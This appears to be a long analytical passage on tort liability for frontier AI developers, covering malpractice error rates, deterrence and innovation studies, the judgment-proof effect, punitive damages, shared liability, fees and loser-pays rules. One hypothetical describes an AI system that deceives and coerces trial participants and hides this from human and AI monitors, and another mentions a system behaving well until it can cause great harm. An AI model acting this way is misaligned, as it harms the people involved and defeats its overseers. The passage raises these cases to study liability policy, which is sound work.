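David Studdert and colleagues measured how often malpractice claims are wrongly paid or wrongly refused in *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (2006). Doctors reviewed 1,452 closed claims from American malpractice insurers and judged whether a medical error had injured the patient. Claims led to payment in 73 per cent of the cases where an error had injured the patient and in 28 per cent of the cases that involved no error. Most of the claims settled, so the figures reflect settlements as well as jury verdicts.

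Error rates like these would weaken a developer's incentives but not remove them. The $60 million safety programme from the earlier examples cuts annual harm from $100 million to $20 million. If courts and settlements made a careless developer pay 73 per cent of the time and a careful one 28 per cent of the time, the developer would spend about $66 million a year with the programme and $73 million without it. It would still run the programme, but the margin would be small. Errors are likely to be more common in AI cases than in medical ones, because doctors can check a colleague's work against professional standards.

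### Whether liability makes anyone safer

Hospitals provide some of the best evidence, because states have changed their malpractice laws at different times. In *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (2022), Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black compared hospitals in five states that capped damages for pain and suffering between 2003 and 2005 with hospitals in states that did not change their rules, using standard indicators of preventable harm to patients. Safety gradually worsened in the states with new caps, which suggests that the threat of larger awards had been making hospitals more careful.

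Michael Frakes and Anupam Jena, in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (2016), found no such deterioration after caps, but care seemed to improve when states began to hold doctors to a higher standard. The two papers leave the effect of smaller awards uncertain, but the second suggests that what the law requires can matter more than how much a defendant pays for falling short. That would favour defining reasonable care for AI developers, for instance through published testing standards, over arguing about the size of verdicts.

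Hospitals are an imperfect guide to AI companies. Doctors and hospitals carry insurance, so an extra award often costs the hospital little directly. A frontier developer that pays its own judgments might respond more strongly to them. But hospitals know roughly how to reduce infections, while a developer may have to invent a way to keep its model from ever encouraging a delusion.

Evidence from small aircraft points in the other direction. Since 1994 American manufacturers of small planes have generally escaped product liability once a plane is 18 years old. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), by Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok, found that accidents became less likely when planes passed that age. Helland and Tabarrok attribute this to pilots and owners taking more care once they could no longer expect to recover from the manufacturer. The result fits cases where the user is the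 least cost avoider, such as a lawyer who files a chatbot's citations unchecked. It has little bearing on people like Soelberg, who could not have taken more care, or on strangers, who never controlled the product.

### Whether liability stops innovation

Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore's *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993) compared American manufacturers with different liability costs. At low and moderate levels, companies with higher liability costs spent more on research and introduced more new products. At the average level in their sample, liability raised research spending relative to sales by about 15 per cent. At very high levels the effect reversed. Companies seem to have redesigned their products when liability was moderate and abandoned them when it was extreme.

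This result is the most useful one for this dispute because it makes the answer depend on the amount of liability. On the private suits alone, OpenAI's liability is well within the range where a company would be expected to redesign its products. If several states recovered what Oregon wants, its liability might fall outside that range. The comparison is loose because the study covered ordinary manufacturers in the 1980s, and more research spending at an AI company may produce a more powerful model instead of a safer one.

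Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo have published two studies of medical technology, with results that point in opposite directions. *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017) found that inventors applied for fewer patents on medical devices after states limited doctors' and hospitals' liability. Doctors who faced less risk of being sued presumably had less reason to buy safer equipment. By the same logic, companies that could be sued for using a careless AI agent would pay for better monitoring tools, and someone would develop them.

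*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022) examines how suits against a supplier affected innovation in medical implants. In the late 1980s a small company called Vitek sold jaw implants containing a material made from DuPont's Teflon. The implants failed, Vitek went bankrupt, and patients sued DuPont, which had earned a few cents on each implant. DuPont won nearly all the cases but spent tens of millions of dollars on its defence. DuPont and other large suppliers then restricted sales to makers of permanent implants. Patenting of implants fell by roughly a third relative to other medical devices, although the suppliers' own patenting of implant materials did not fall significantly. In 1998 Congress protected suppliers of raw materials for implants from most such suits.

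DuPont's experience is the strongest support in this literature for the complaint about defence costs, because the harm to innovation came from suits that DuPont won. A frontier developer could be in a similar position if it sells model access to a small company that builds a tool for epilepsy patients. If the small company can't pay its judgments and the developer earns a few thousand dollars a year from the account, one suit could cost the developer decades of that income, and its simplest response is to refuse medical customers. The analogy is weaker when the model itself causes the harm. Nobody found that DuPont's Teflon was defective for its ordinary uses, whereas the fault in a medical chatbot may lie in the developer's model.

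Vaccines are the clearest case of liability driving products off the market. According to the Supreme Court in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), manufacturers of the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough faced nine product liability suits between 1978 and 1981, and more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers stopped selling it. The third, Lederle, estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine. Congress responded in 1986 with a compensation programme that replaced most of the suits. Later research did not support the main fear behind the suits, that the vaccine caused permanent brain damage.

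AI developers are much further from that point. Even if every state claimed as much per person as Oregon, the total would be about eight times the annualised revenue that OpenAI reached in 2025, and plaintiffs' opening demands exceed what courts award. Vaccine makers also had other products to sell, so dropping one vaccine cost them little. OpenAI's business depends on its models, so it is more likely to restrict what ChatGPT will discuss than to withdraw it. The closest parallel to the lost vaccines would be a chatbot that no longer answers questions about medicines, and that loss would not show up in patent counts or sales figures.

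## Harms that produce too few suits

When the maker of the jaw implants went bankrupt, patients could sue DuPont instead. If a frontier developer caused a disaster that cost more than the company was worth, the victims might have no richer defendant to sue. Other harms might lead to no suits at all, because each loss is too small to justify a lawyer, because nobody can tell which model was involved, or because no court survives to hear the case. In these cases developers have too little to fear from tort law, which is the opposite of the problem the critics describe.

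### Disasters that cost more than the developer has

Suppose a developer worth $500 billion releases a model with a 1 per cent chance of causing $5 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $50 billion, but the developer cannot lose more than it has, so it expects to lose only $5 billion. It therefore has only a tenth of the financial incentive it should have to prevent the disaster. This is called the judgment-proof effect, after firms that cannot pay the damages they owe. A $10 billion safety programme that halved the risk would prevent $25 billion of expected harm but save the developer only $2.5 billion, so a developer that cared only about money would not adopt it.

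*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion and warns that someone might use an AI system to spread a worse virus.

Insurers often make their customers more careful, but they offer little help with harms this large. Weil told Filan that policies tend to stop at about $10 billion, which Filan calculated would cover roughly 1,000 deaths. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) reports that the largest AI companies cannot buy as much cover as they want, partly because insurers have no reliable record of past losses. Some of these companies have considered setting aside investors' money instead. That would help them pay ordinary claims, but it would not increase the maximum they could lose.

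A developer in this position also has little reason to limit the size of a disaster. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets choosing between two ways to release a model. One carries a 1 per cent risk of $1 trillion of damage. The other is more profitable but carries a 1 per cent risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it chooses the more profitable release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the developer took reasonable care, and it would then owe nothing. Ramakrishnan counts this in favour of negligence, and adds that a company's lawyers could then tell its executives that careful testing might save the company.

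Another of his examples shows the limit of this advantage. A developer with $5 billion in assets faces a 2 per cent chance of causing $200 billion of harm. It can cut the risk to 1 per cent for $10 million, to 0.5 per cent for $50 million, or to 0.1 per cent for $200 million. The most expensive option is best for society, since it prevents $3.8 billion of expected harm. Under strict liability the developer would choose the $10 million option. Under negligence it might spend $50 million, if juries accepted that as reasonable care. But with no precautions the developer would expect to lose only $100 million (2 per cent of $5 billion), so neither rule would make it worth spending $200 million.

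The incentive can get worse after a disaster. A developer that expects a ruinous judgment has little more to lose, and Ramakrishnan fears it might rush out a riskier model to try to earn enough to survive.

### Losses too small or too hard to trace

The 10,000 small businesses that each lost $2,000 to a faulty accounting tool had no reason to sue individually. A class action could help them, unless they had agreed to private arbitration when they signed up. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a model bill that would allow class actions against frontier developers, ban forced arbitration and let attorneys general seek penalties. State suits like Oregon's can also cover losses too small for individual suits, though a state still has to show how much harm people suffered.

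Some harms give nobody a right to sue. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, gives political disinformation as an example. He accepts that a tax works better than lawsuits for a harm like climate change, where officials can measure each company's emissions but nobody can trace a particular flood to one company. But he expects that most AI risks will be hard to measure in advance, and that victims will be able to trace their injuries to a particular system.

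That is true of a chatbot that keeps transcripts, but less true of published weights. A developer's logs may show that a hacker used a model on the developer's servers, but not that he ran a downloaded copy. The need to prove causation can therefore reward a developer for choosing the riskier form of release, as Ramakrishnan points out. Under negligence, but not under strict liability, the developer must weigh this advantage against the chance that a jury will find the release careless.

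Courts have sometimes relaxed the rules of proof when many injured people would otherwise recover nothing. Women whose mothers had taken the drug DES during pregnancy often could not discover which company had made the pills. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court let them recover from the manufacturers according to each company's share of the market. Calabresi, by then a federal judge, eased the proof of causation in *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a drug overdose case. He wrote that if conduct is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it.

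Calabresi's rule would help a family that sued because a model was tested for two weeks when it needed ten, since the family would not have to show exactly what the other eight weeks would have revealed. *Sindell* would be harder to apply to AI because models, unlike DES, vary by maker, and some help a hacker more than others. A model that anyone can download for free also has no sales from which to calculate a market share.

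Weil describes a chain of events in which Meta publishes a model, Chinese companies learn from it and catch up, OpenAI hurries to stay ahead, and OpenAI's next model hurts someone. Meta's decision contributed to the injury, but the chain is too long for any court to plausibly hold Meta liable. Weil suggests that some direct regulation of open releases may be the answer.

### Charging for the disaster that did not happen

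In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes where compensation would not be feasible, including human extinction, a collapse that leaves no working courts, and damage too large for anyone to pay for. Since courts could not make a developer pay after such a catastrophe, he proposes punitive damages in earlier, smaller cases that reveal the same danger.

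He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. When it cannot find enough volunteers honestly, it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from the people and the weaker AI system that monitor it. The drug injures 100 participants, causing each $100,000 of harm. A jury finds that deploying the system created a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. Each participant would receive $100,000 in compensation and $20 million in punitive damages.

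Weil's award covers harm that nobody has suffered, whereas Polinsky and Shavell's multiplier makes up for victims who do not sue. Weil would make the award larger when precautions against the small harm would also reduce the risk of the large one. A system that deceives its monitors would therefore lead to a much larger award than one that misreads a dosage table.

Weil calls the legal barriers "formidable". Plaintiffs could seldom prove the malice or recklessness that courts require for punitive damages. The award in the clinical trial, at 200 to one, is also far above the ratio that *State Farm* usually allows. *Philip Morris* could also be an obstacle, as it is to the multiplier. Weil argues that his proposal fits the deterrent purpose of punitive damages, and that state courts or legislatures could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness. But they could not remove the constitutional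 limits. He prefers legislation because developers need to know about the liability before they decide what to release.

The other difficulty is estimating the risk. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI experts that Friedman cites, the median respondent put the chance of an extinction-level event caused by AI at 5 per cent, and a tenth of respondents put it at 25 per cent or more. Weil told Filan that jurors would face the narrower question of how large a risk the developer should have recognised when it deployed this particular system. The way the system failed would be evidence, and each side would call experts. He thinks jurors' estimates can be imprecise as long as they are not biased in one direction, because developers respond to the award they expect on average.

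That defence is weaker if jurors share a bias. People who have just heard how a machine deceived its overseers may overestimate how close it came to catastrophe. The total punitive award is also very sensitive to the jury's estimate of a small probability. It would fall from $2 billion to $20 million if the jury put the risk at 0.002 per cent instead of 0.2 per cent. Weil replies that every safety policy depends on some estimate of risk, and that regulators would have to make theirs earlier, with less evidence.

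Weil's remedy also requires enough near misses. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he calculates that with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages could deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest sum anyone can insure. With only ten, the limit would be ten times that sum. If insurance stops at $10 billion, those limits are $10 trillion and $100 billion, and the second is less than the estimated $125 billion cost of Hurricane Katrina. A system that behaved well until it could do enormous damage might cause no near misses at all. If near misses turned out to be rare, Weil would consider requiring official approval before release, as the United States does for medicines.

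The proposal could also recreate the problem of repeated punishment. Weil divides the $2 billion among 100 participants. If they sued separately and each jury awarded damages for the whole risk, the developer would pay $200 billion.

He pairs punitive damages with compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. Harvard College (2026) advertised a February talk by him on the same combination. A developer could release a model only if it found an insurer to cover it or investors to provide enough capital. Insurers now offer little cover, so this rule could in effect ban some models until insurers learn to price the risk.

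### Rivals and the government as insurers

Friedman proposes that if a frontier developer could not pay for a catastrophe it caused, the other frontier developers would cover the rest, in proportion to how risky each was. The formula for each share might use computing power, model size and AI revenue. The idea comes from state guaranty associations, through which insurance companies pay the claims of a competitor that fails.

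Suppose the $500 billion developer has four rivals of the same size. After a $5 trillion disaster, the five companies together could pay $2.5 trillion, half the harm instead of a tenth. But the developer that caused the disaster would still lose only its own $500 billion. Its incentives would improve only if its rivals pressured it, for instance through shared safety tools or agreements to accept outside audits. In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman cites large American law firms, many of which have set up joint insurance arrangements although they compete for clients.

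The scheme depends on companies knowing enough about each other's secret work to tell who is being careless and, as Friedman acknowledges, on courts holding developers liable. He suggests an antitrust exemption to remove any doubt about whether competitors may cooperate in this way. He would normally make the responsible company pay everything it had before its rivals paid anything, so that it could not take risks with their money. But he thinks lawmakers might want to keep a company in business if, for example, it was close to a major safety breakthrough.

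Trout proposes that any company training a model above a certain size pay the government a risk-based fee for each training run, and that the government cover the cost of a disaster. He thinks Weil's punitive damages would send developers too weak a signal, and that some might decide good lawyers were a better investment than safety.

To set the fee, the government would survey experts, including the developers. It would use a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which pays respondents more if their answer proves more common than the group predicted. In theory, honest answers then earn the most, provided each respondent expects most of the others to be honest. Developers would still have a reason to understate the danger, so Trout suggests ignoring a company's own estimate when setting its fee and drawing most respondents from outside the industry. He admits that the method needs more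 testing.

A government could not compensate anyone after human extinction either, but the developer would already have paid the fee, so its incentive would remain. For smaller disasters, taxpayers might bear most of the cost, because Trout recommends spending the fees on safety research instead of saving them. The fee would also be based on guesses about a model that nobody had yet trained, while Weil's jurors would at least have seen a system fail.

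Both proposals could discourage size more than carelessness. Trout criticises the fees that nuclear operators once paid for government cover because the fees depended on a plant's power output and gave operators no extra reason to be careful. Friedman's formula has a similar weakness unless it also measures precautions, and so does Trout's fee if it depends mainly on computing power.

With a 1 per cent chance of a $5 trillion disaster and five developers worth $500 billion each, the expected payments would be:

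| Scheme | Developer at risk of causing the disaster | Its four rivals | Works only if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability alone | $5 billion | $0 | The developer can pay for the harm |
| Weil's punitive damages | Up to $50 billion | $0 | Near misses come first and juries can price them |
| Friedman's shared liability | $5 billion | $20 billion | Courts find developers liable and rivals can monitor them |
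| Trout's fee | $50 billion | $0 | Experts estimate the risk honestly and well |

### Findings that become evidence

Even a developer that could pay for all the harm it caused might respond to the threat of suits by learning less about its models. Ramakrishnan explains that if a company tests for a danger and finds it, the results could help future plaintiffs prove that the model caused their injury and that the company knew of the risk, which could support punitive damages. The company could also use careful testing in its defence, but he thinks that companies often have reason not to test.

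In other industries, American regulators can counteract this by ordering manufacturers to test chemicals or report dangerous products, but no agency has comparable powers over frontier models. Ramakrishnan finds the gap especially worrying because the dangers are still poorly understood and most of the people able to study them work for the developers. Outside evaluators depend on the developers for access, so they have reason not to upset them. Strict liability would not solve the problem, because juries would probably still award more damages against a company that had known of the danger.

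Iowa's count over OpenAI's agent testing, which followed the company's admissions about Hugging Face, shows how a disclosure can lead to a legal claim. OpenAI could hardly have hidden an attack on another company, but a danger that appeared only in internal tests would be much easier to hide.

Lawsuits can also reveal information. In discovery, the stage before trial when each side must hand over relevant documents, plaintiffs can obtain internal messages that a company would never publish. Ramakrishnan cites research showing that private lawyers' investigations have helped trigger car recalls. The early suits' allegations of hurried testing are weaker evidence, because plaintiffs made them in their complaints, before discovery began.

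Discovery works well when employees have already argued about a danger in writing, as the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs say OpenAI's staff did, but it cannot produce the results of a test that nobody ran. Many cases also settle before the public sees the documents, and all of them begin after someone has been hurt. Testing can create evidence for plaintiffs, but a company that avoids it also takes a legal risk, since a jury may find the omission careless. No one has measured which effect is stronger among AI developers, though the loss of testing probably matters more for dangers that nobody yet understands.

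Ramakrishnan suggests several ways for legislatures to improve these incentives. A developer that lost a case could owe extra damages if it had not tried to discover and disclose the incident, or had not hired independent investigators. After a catastrophe, its directors and officers could be personally liable if the company had not hired such investigators. He doubts that these measures would be enough, and concludes that the law must also require developers to investigate and reduce risks in advance, and empower outsiders to check that they do. In 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation might be premature, but he changed his mind because highly dangerous capabilities had begun to emerge.

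Weil still wants to rely mainly on liability, because he thinks regulators know too little to write good rules for frontier AI. But he accepts regulation for some cases that liability handles badly, such as the indirect effects of open releases and theft by foreign governments. The disagreement is mainly about whether liability or regulation should play the larger role.

### Everyday injuries and rare disasters

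The judgment-proof effect contradicts part of the repeated-suits objection, whose third premise is that a developer's costs have no limit tied to the harm. Bankruptcy limits what a developer pays, and in a disaster that limit could be far below the harm. The same company could pay too much for everyday injuries, once mistaken verdicts and legal fees are included, and too little for a catastrophe.

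Ball doubts that the company's managers think carefully about extreme losses. Even if they did, the company would give a catastrophe too little weight, because most of the loss would fall on other people.

Overpaying for everyday injuries does not make up for the lack of liability for disasters. A developer that pays too much in suits over medical advice has a reason to refuse medical questions, but no extra reason to guard against a pandemic. It may even have less reason. If ordinary suits cost the $500 billion developer $100 billion, it would have only $400 billion left to lose and would give the $5 trillion disaster 8 per cent of its proper weight instead of 10.

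Reducing all liability would make this worse. If Congress capped a developer's total liability at $50 billion, the developer would have more reason to offer useful medical advice, but it would give the disaster only 1 per cent of its proper weight.

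## Loser-pays rules

A loser-pays rule mainly discourages claims that are unlikely to succeed, unlike a cap on total liability. If a family sued OpenAI under such a rule and lost, the family would owe most of the company's legal costs. If the family won, OpenAI would have to pay the family's lawyers as well as damages.

### Which claims people would bring

Let p be the plaintiff's chance of winning, J the award, c her legal costs and d the defendant's. Under the American rule she pays c whatever happens, so suing is worthwhile if

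pJ ≥ c.

Under loser-pays she pays nothing if she wins and both sides' costs if she loses, so she sues if

pJ ≥ (1 − p)(c + d).

The expected award is the same under both rules, so a plaintiff is better off under loser-pays when her expected legal costs under that rule, (1 − p)(c + d), are less than c, the amount she would pay if each side covered its own costs. This holds when p, her chance of winning, is greater than d/(c + d), the defendant's share of the total legal costs. If both sides spend the same, the threshold is one half.

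Suppose a suit would cost each side $200,000. A plaintiff with a 60 per cent chance of winning $300,000 expects to recover $180,000. She would not sue under the American rule, where she would pay $200,000 in legal costs, but she would sue under loser-pays, where she would pay $160,000 on average (40 per cent of $400,000). A plaintiff with a 20 per cent chance of winning $1.2 million expects to recover $240,000. She would sue under the American rule but not under loser-pays, where she would pay $320,000 on average (80 per cent of $400,000).

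Shavell (1982), in *Suit, Settlement, and Trial*, also considered two one-way rules. Under one, a losing defendant pays the plaintiff's costs, but a losing plaintiff pays only her own. The other gives the same advantage to the defendant.

| Rule | Expected costs, 60% claim for $300,000 | Does she sue? | Expected costs, 20% claim for $1.2 million | Does she sue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American rule | $200,000 | No | $200,000 | Yes |
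| Loser-pays | $160,000 | Yes | $320,000 | No |
| One-way, for plaintiffs | $80,000 | Yes | $160,000 | Yes |
| One-way, for defendants | $280,000 | No | $360,000 | No |

Suits that meet these conditions are worthwhile for plaintiffs, but Shavell showed that they are often not the suits that are worth their cost to society. Loser-pays can also allow valuable suits that the American rule prevents. Take one of the 10,000 businesses that lost $2,000 to a faulty accounting tool, and suppose a suit costs each side $10,000. With a 95 per cent chance of winning, the business expects to recover $1,900 and to pay $1,000 in costs under loser-pays, compared with $10,000 under the American rule. Its threat to sue is therefore credible under loser-pays, which gives the developer a reason to make the repair.

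One-way rules for plaintiffs are the most common form of fee shifting in the United States, according to *Rule 82 & Tort Reform* (Rennie, 2012). Congress and state legislatures use them to encourage suits that serve a public purpose, such as those enforcing civil rights or environmental law.

### Settlement, spending and risk

Loser-pays changes what a claim is worth in settlement. Helland and Yoon's *Estimating Effects of English Rule on Litigation Outcomes* (2014) sets out a simple model in which both sides agree on the odds and split the savings from avoiding a trial. In that model, the $1.2 million claim with a 20 per cent chance of success would settle for $240,000 under the American rule and $120,000 under loser-pays. If the plaintiff's chance were 80 per cent, loser-pays would raise the settlement from $960,000 to $1.08 million.

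Loser-pays rules make settlement less likely when each side thinks it will probably win. Suppose a plaintiff thinks she has a 70 per cent chance of winning $1 million, the developer thinks she has a 40 per cent chance, and a trial would cost each side $200,000. Under the American rule, she would accept anything above $500,000 and the developer would pay up to $600,000, so they can settle. Under loser-pays, each side thinks the other will probably have to pay both sides' legal costs. She now wants at least $580,000 and the developer will pay no more than $560,000, so they go to trial. Early AI cases are likely to produce this kind of disagreement, since no appeal court has decided basic questions such as whether a chatbot is a product.

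*The Effects of Fee Shifting on the Settlement Rate* uses Coase's reasoning to challenge this prediction. If both sides are that optimistic, they could agree to loser-pays even under the American rule, and would then go to trial under either rule. American courts generally enforce such agreements, and in 1991 President George H. W. Bush ordered federal lawyers to offer them when the government brought a civil suit. Risk aversion also weakens the prediction, because loser-pays raises the stakes of a trial and gives cautious parties more reason to settle.

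The higher stakes can also lead both sides to spend more. Suppose a developer has a 60 per cent chance of winning a $5 million case, and each side is spending $1 million. Another expert would cost $500,000 and raise that chance to 65 per cent. Under the American rule the expert would save only $250,000 in expected damages, so the developer would not hire one. Under loser-pays, hiring the expert would cut the developer's expected bill for damages and legal costs from $2.8 million to about $2.6 million, because the plaintiff would probably have to pay for the expert. The plaintiff has a similar reason to hire more experts. Countries with loser-pays rules limit this by making the loser pay only part of the winner's costs, often between half and two thirds.

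The filing conditions assume that plaintiffs care only about averages, which few injured people do. Under loser-pays, the plaintiff with the 60 per cent claim would gain $20,000 on average but have a 40 per cent chance of owing $400,000. *The American Rule on Attorney Fee Allocation* (Vargo, 1993) describes a London widow, Pauline Hughes, who sued her husband's doctors after he died following gall bladder surgery. Nobody accused her of abusing the courts, and she won $396,000 at trial. She lost on appeal and owed $290,000 in legal fees, about half of it to the doctors. After a public outcry, the lawyers reduced the total to $216,000.

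A company that faces many suits can treat one loss as an ordinary expense. Vargo cites a study of 529 California jury trials that suggested insurers made low offers, or none, partly to exploit plaintiffs' fear of losing. He expects loser-pays rules to make that tactic more effective.

### Florida's experiment

In 1980 the Florida Medical Association persuaded the state legislature to adopt loser-pays for medical malpractice suits, arguing that it would discourage weak claims. The rule applied to injuries between July 1980 and the end of September 1985, so researchers can compare suits with and without it in the same state.

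Hughes and Snyder (1995), in *Litigation and Settlement under the English and American Rules*, found that plaintiffs won more often at trial under loser-pays, and that jury awards and settlements were larger. They concluded that the claims that survived the early stages were stronger on average. Their earlier paper found that plaintiffs dropped 54 per cent of claims under loser-pays and 44 per cent under the American rule, which also suggested that loser-pays was removing weak claims.

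Helland and Yoon re-examined the experiment with more data and a different method. A simple comparison of jury awards could mislead, because the rule may change which cases reach trial. In their data, about 26 per cent of the claims that plaintiffs did not drop went to court under loser-pays, compared with about 21 per cent under the American rule. They assumed that the extra cases would have settled under the American rule. They then compared awards twice, leaving out first the largest loser-pays awards and then the smallest, since the extra cases might have produced either. The true effect should lie between the two results.

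Under loser-pays, the median jury award rose on either assumption, from about $225,000 to between $335,000 and $685,000 in 2011 dollars. The effect on the average award was unclear. The average settlement was $321,000 under loser-pays and at most $268,000 in similar cases under the American rule. The published version of the paper, *Estimating the Effects of the English Rule*, also found that settlements rose.

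The two teams disagree about other effects. Helland and Yoon found that plaintiffs dropped slightly fewer claims under loser-pays, and that fewer of the remaining claims settled. Hughes and Snyder had found the opposite on both points. They also reported much higher defence costs, while Helland and Yoon found no clear increase. Helland and Yoon suggest that the two teams' settlement findings may differ because they defined a trial differently, or because Hughes and Snyder used cases from the mid-1970s, when fewer claims settled.

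If claims were stronger on average, people may have brought fewer weak claims, more strong ones, or both. The timing of suits suggests that some plaintiffs wanted the rule. Filings over injuries from 1984 jumped in August and September 1985, just before Florida returned to the American rule. Helland and Yoon think plaintiffs were hurrying so that loser-pays would cover them. They also found a smaller rush in 1980, when plaintiffs filed before loser-pays took effect, presumably to avoid it. The filing conditions predict this pattern if the later rush involved stronger claims, but the dates alone cannot show how strong the claims were.

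The doctors who had asked for the rule later pressed for its repeal. The Florida Medical Association complained that the rule had greatly increased legal spending, and pointed to a case where a doctor had to pay a multimillion-dollar fee to the plaintiff's lawyers. Because Florida had also exempted insolvent people from paying the winner's fees, a doctor sued by an insolvent patient paid his own lawyers even if he won, and both sides' lawyers if he lost.

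### Alaska's partial rule

Alaska has made losers pay part of the winner's legal fees since the nineteenth century, apparently because of how the territory inherited its legal code. Under its Rule 82, a plaintiff who wins money at trial receives an extra 20 per cent of the first $25,000 and 10 per cent of the rest. A defendant who wins at trial recovers 30 per cent of its reasonable fees. A family that won $5 million from a developer would receive about $500,000 more towards its legal fees. If the family lost and the developer had reasonably spent $3 million on lawyers, the family could owe $900,000.

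Judges can change these amounts. In 1992 the state's Supreme Court let stand a $152,000 award against a man who had lost a wrongful dismissal suit against an oil company, but called its size "disturbing". Since 1993 judges have been able to reduce an award so onerous that it would discourage people in a similar position from suing.

Di Pietro, Carns and Kelley (1995), in *Alaska's English Rule*, studied more than 1,000 state and federal case files and interviewed judges and 161 lawyers in Anchorage. They found that courts seldom awarded fees, that winners often did not collect them, and that Alaska's loser-pays rule seldom affected whether people sued. The rule had little effect on frivolous claims and increased filings in some cases. It mattered most to people of moderate means, who had assets but could not easily afford to lose them. Almost three quarters of the lawyers still wanted to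 keep the rule. The Alaska Judicial Council, which published the study, advised other lawmakers to consider the likely consequences carefully before adopting fee shifting wholesale.

The study had no comparison group, because Rule 82 covers most civil cases in Alaska. Rennie later compared the state's federal court, which applies the rule to many claims under state law, with courts in similar federal districts from 1997 to 2010. Its court had fewer civil suits than the national average but about as many as the similar districts, which weakens the argument that the rule reduces lawsuits. The comparison does not show what a full loser-pays rule would do, since a losing plaintiff in Alaska usually owes only a fraction of the defendant's fees.

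### Why winning defendants often cannot collect

Plaintiffs, like developers, can be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay what they owe. If a bereaved family with $50,000 in savings owed OpenAI $3 million in legal fees, the company would recover at most $50,000, and bankruptcy law might protect some of that. The family's lawyer would not normally owe the rest. Pursuing the family would also be bad publicity.

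As a result, loser-pays deters plaintiffs according to their wealth as well as the strength of their claims. Suppose two families each have a 20 per cent chance of winning $5 million, and each has a lawyer who will take the case for a share of the award. The first family has $50,000, so its expected loss in fees is $40,000 (80 per cent of $50,000). That is small compared with its expected award, so it sues. The second family has a house and savings worth $1.5 million, so its expected loss is $1.2 million. That is more than the $1 million it could expect to win even if the developer paid its lawyer, so it does not sue.

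Some advocates of loser-pays rules suggest that plaintiffs could insure themselves against losing. In England, from 2000, plaintiffs who bought such insurance and won could make the defendant reimburse the premium. Rupert Jackson, a judge who reviewed the system, concluded that defendants would spend less if they stopped reimbursing premiums and paid their own lawyers even when they won.

Since April 2013, plaintiffs who lose injury claims in England have usually not had to pay the defendant's costs, though defendants who lose still pay most of the plaintiff's. A plaintiff may still have to pay if, for example, she was fundamentally dishonest or a judge threw out her claim because it had no reasonable basis. If she wins less than the defendant had offered her, the defendant can take some of its costs out of her damages. In return for this protection, plaintiffs generally have to pay for their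 own insurance and for any bonus their lawyers charge for winning.

The new rule also covers claims over deaths. If Bowen Wan's parents had brought an honest and reasonable claim in England and lost, they would not normally have to pay OpenAI's legal fees. American reformers who want a full loser-pays rule for such families would go further than England now does.

### What a frontier developer would gain and lose

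Developers can afford to spend far more on a case than most families' lawyers can. Suppose a family has a $5 million claim, its lawyer would spend $300,000, and the developer would spend $3 million. The developer would account for 91 per cent of the total spending, so the family would be better off under loser-pays than under the American rule, where each side pays its own costs, only if its chance of winning were above 91 per cent. Suing would be worthwhile with a 6 per cent chance of winning under the American rule, but would require about a 40 per cent chance under loser-pays. The effect of loser-pays also depends on any limit on recoverable costs. If courts let the developer recover no more than $1 million, the family would need only about a 21 per cent chance.

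A claim with poor odds can still be a good one. When Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, it was unclear whether a court would treat a chatbot as a product. A full loser-pays rule would discourage the early suits that settle such questions, unless the plaintiffs had too little money for the rule to matter. It would discourage later plaintiffs much less if they had clear evidence that a developer had ignored a cheap precaution. If the developer was the least cost avoider in those cases, it would pay more than it does now because it would also owe the victims' legal costs.

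The effect on careful developers depends mostly on whether they can collect. In the earlier example, a careful developer loses two of 20 trials by mistake, each loss costs it $5 million in damages, and each defence costs $3 million. A careless developer loses 18. If each plaintiff spends $1 million, and all 20 sue whatever the rule, the developers expect to pay:

| Rule | Careful developer | Careless developer |
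|---|---|---|
| American rule | $70 million | $150 million |
| Loser-pays, and every losing plaintiff pays in full | $18 million | $162 million |
| Loser-pays, and no losing plaintiff can pay | $72 million | $168 million |

Both versions of loser-pays widen the gap in costs between the two developers, which gives them more reason to be careful. But a mistaken verdict costs a developer $9 million, including its own defence, compared with $8 million under the American rule. If losing plaintiffs cannot pay, the careful developer is slightly worse off than under the American rule. It would also have a reason to settle weak claims, since it could not recover the $3 million it would spend to win at trial.

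The best argument for the rule concerns these defence costs. Gryphon (2011), who supports loser-pays, argues that the American rule lets people force settlements with claims they know are bad. She quotes the law professor John Langbein, who complained that a successful defence can cost so much that the victory "has brought me to the poorhouse". Such costs are a serious problem for a small company building a medical chatbot, but much less so for OpenAI. R Street mentions the lack of a loser-pays rule as one reason frivolous suits threaten new technologies, but its essay does not develop the point or include the rule in its list of proposals.

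Loser-pays rules would partly address two of the four complaints in the repeated-suits objection. They would reduce the number of weak suits by people with assets and repay some of the cost of defending against them. They would not stop juries from reaching different verdicts about the same design, and they would make each mistaken verdict more expensive. They also would not stop several juries from punishing a developer for the same decision. The 37 Tumbler Ridge claims would probably continue under loser-pays rules if the plaintiffs' lawyers thought the evidence was strong, and OpenAI would owe more in each case it lost.

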